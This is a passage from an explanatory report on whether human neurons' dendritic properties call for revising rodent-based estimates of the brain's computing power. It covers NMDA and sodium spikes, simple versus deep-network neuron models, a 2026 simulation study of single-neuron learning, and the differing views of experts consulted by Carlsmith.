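The rat cell used for the deep-network estimate is an unusual choice to represent the human cortex, because its distant dendrites can drive bursts of output spikes. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that distant dendrites rarely do this in human layer 5 cells. A program that only has to predict a human cell's output could therefore simplify these dendrites, or perhaps ignore much of what happens in them. On this evidence, the estimate from the rat cell could be too high for many human layer 5 cells.

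NMDA spikes may also be a reason to lower rodent-based estimates, since NMDA receptors made the rat cell so hard to imitate. If these spikes are rarer in the living human brain, as they were in Testa-Silva and colleagues' slices, a human neuron might be closer to the rat model without NMDA receptors, which a network with only one hidden layer could imitate. But the human FCI scores were high because the models assumed unusually strong synapses and steeply voltage-dependent NMDA receptors, so whether to raise or lower the estimates may depend on which measurements of human synapses are right.

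Sodium spikes give little reason to adjust rodent-based estimates up or down, because they work similarly in humans and rodents, and the extra places where they can start in human dendrites add little computation.

Imitating a neuron can take far more computation than the neuron contributes to the brain's work, which is the strongest reason to expect a lower figure. Carlsmith lists several cases in which simple models did well. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in a detailed pyramidal neuron model's responses, compared with 82% for a single layer. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated a layer 2/3 cell receiving inputs like those in a living brain, and predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy using one nonlinear function for all the dendrites together.

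These results don't prove that the remaining few per cent is unimportant. As Carlsmith points out, researchers rarely know what a given neuron is for, so they can't tell which errors would disrupt its function. Simple models have also succeeded where experiments are easiest, which may not be where neurons are most complicated. But the same uncertainty applies to the deep network, which uses most of its computation to reproduce details that may not matter.

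Estimates that don't use neuron models need no correction for dendrites. One approach takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as early visual processing, and scales up the computing power required to the whole brain. Another uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Sandberg (2016) calculated that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10²² erasures per second, a limit that doesn't depend on the length of dendrites. Carlsmith doesn't consider either approach conclusive.

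### What could force a large revision

Finding that a human neuron has 40 subunits instead of 25 would hardly matter. A large revision would require evidence that neurons need a different kind of model. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues review, for example, treat a single spine as the basic unit. If each of a human neuron's 15,000 synapses had to be modeled as a separate subunit, updated every millisecond, the simple model above would need about 165 million FLOP/s per neuron, roughly 550 times as much as with 25 subunits. But a mouse neuron has a similar number of synapses, so its figure would rise nearly as much, and the earlier estimates would have been too low because the models were too simple, not because they came from rodents.

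Another approach is to show that a single neuron can do something that otherwise takes a very large network. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real layer 5 neuron to classify handwritten digits. Carlsmith wrote that if a neuron succeeded at tasks thought to need very large networks, this would be very strong evidence against simple models. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a biological neuron could do it.

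*What can a neuron compute* (2026) comes close to this test, though only in simulation. The researchers trained a deep network to behave like a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell, then used the network to adjust the strengths and positions of the model's synapses. The resulting neuron classified images and sounds far better than a perceptron or a simple spiking neuron. It also solved XOR and 10-bit parity (deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are active). Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the dendritic nonlinearities or collapsed the dendritic tree.

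This is good evidence that a rodent neuron's dendrites could be useful as well as complicated, and it weakens the case for treating neurons as simple adding devices. It is weaker evidence that matching a neuron takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. An artificial network can compute 10-bit parity with ten threshold units and one output unit, which takes perhaps a couple hundred operations. To justify the higher figure, a neuron would have to succeed at a task that no network can do with little computation.

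A real neuron would also have to find suitable synapses without a computer calculating them. In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) derived a learning rule from cable theory and found that simulated pyramidal neurons could use it to learn computations usually associated with networks. Including learning in a model requires more computation, but not necessarily much more. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates based on standard methods for training artificial networks, which roughly double the computation needed to run one.

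None of this work has yet compared what human and rodent neurons can learn. The most informative next experiment would give human and rat neuron models the same training, using synapse numbers and strengths measured in each species, and then find the smallest artificial network that matches each model on the same tasks. If the networks differed in size by a hundredfold or more, estimates of the brain's computing power would need a revision specific to humans, whereas a twofold difference would be small compared with the other uncertainties.

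### What researchers think

Researchers who study human neurons directly tend to stress how much one cell can do. Tore and colleagues write that a single human pyramidal neuron could perform computations similar to those of a multilayered rodent network. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* quotes the FCI team's view that a human neuron is "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" and multiplies this by the brain's 86 billion neurons. However, the study covered only cortical pyramidal cells.

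Others make a similar case without singling out humans. Panayiota Poirazi, who worked on the dCaAP study, told Quanta Magazine that there may be "a deep network within a single neuron". Attila Losonczy, the senior author of the 2026 mouse study, told Scientific American that dendrites dramatically expand what a neuron can compute. Eilif Muller, who was not involved in the mouse study, sees their importance more in learning. In *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026), he says the study offers a glimpse of how brains can learn quickly without becoming unstable.

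Many of the experts who spoke to Carlsmith expected simple models to be enough for the brain's tasks. One of them, Anthony Zador, had helped show in the early 1990s that a single model neuron can compute XOR, but he still thought that something like a basic spiking neuron without dendrites would capture what a neuron contributes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter expected the computation needed for firing decisions to be "in the noise" compared with that needed for synapses, and was sympathetic to the argument that dendrites' tree structure limits what they can add. Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded by that argument, and Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, doubted that very simple neuron models would be enough.

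These experts were discussing neurons in general, and they disagreed by far more than any measured difference between humans and rodents. Many told Carlsmith that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition a researcher trained in, and wanting one's own research to matter.
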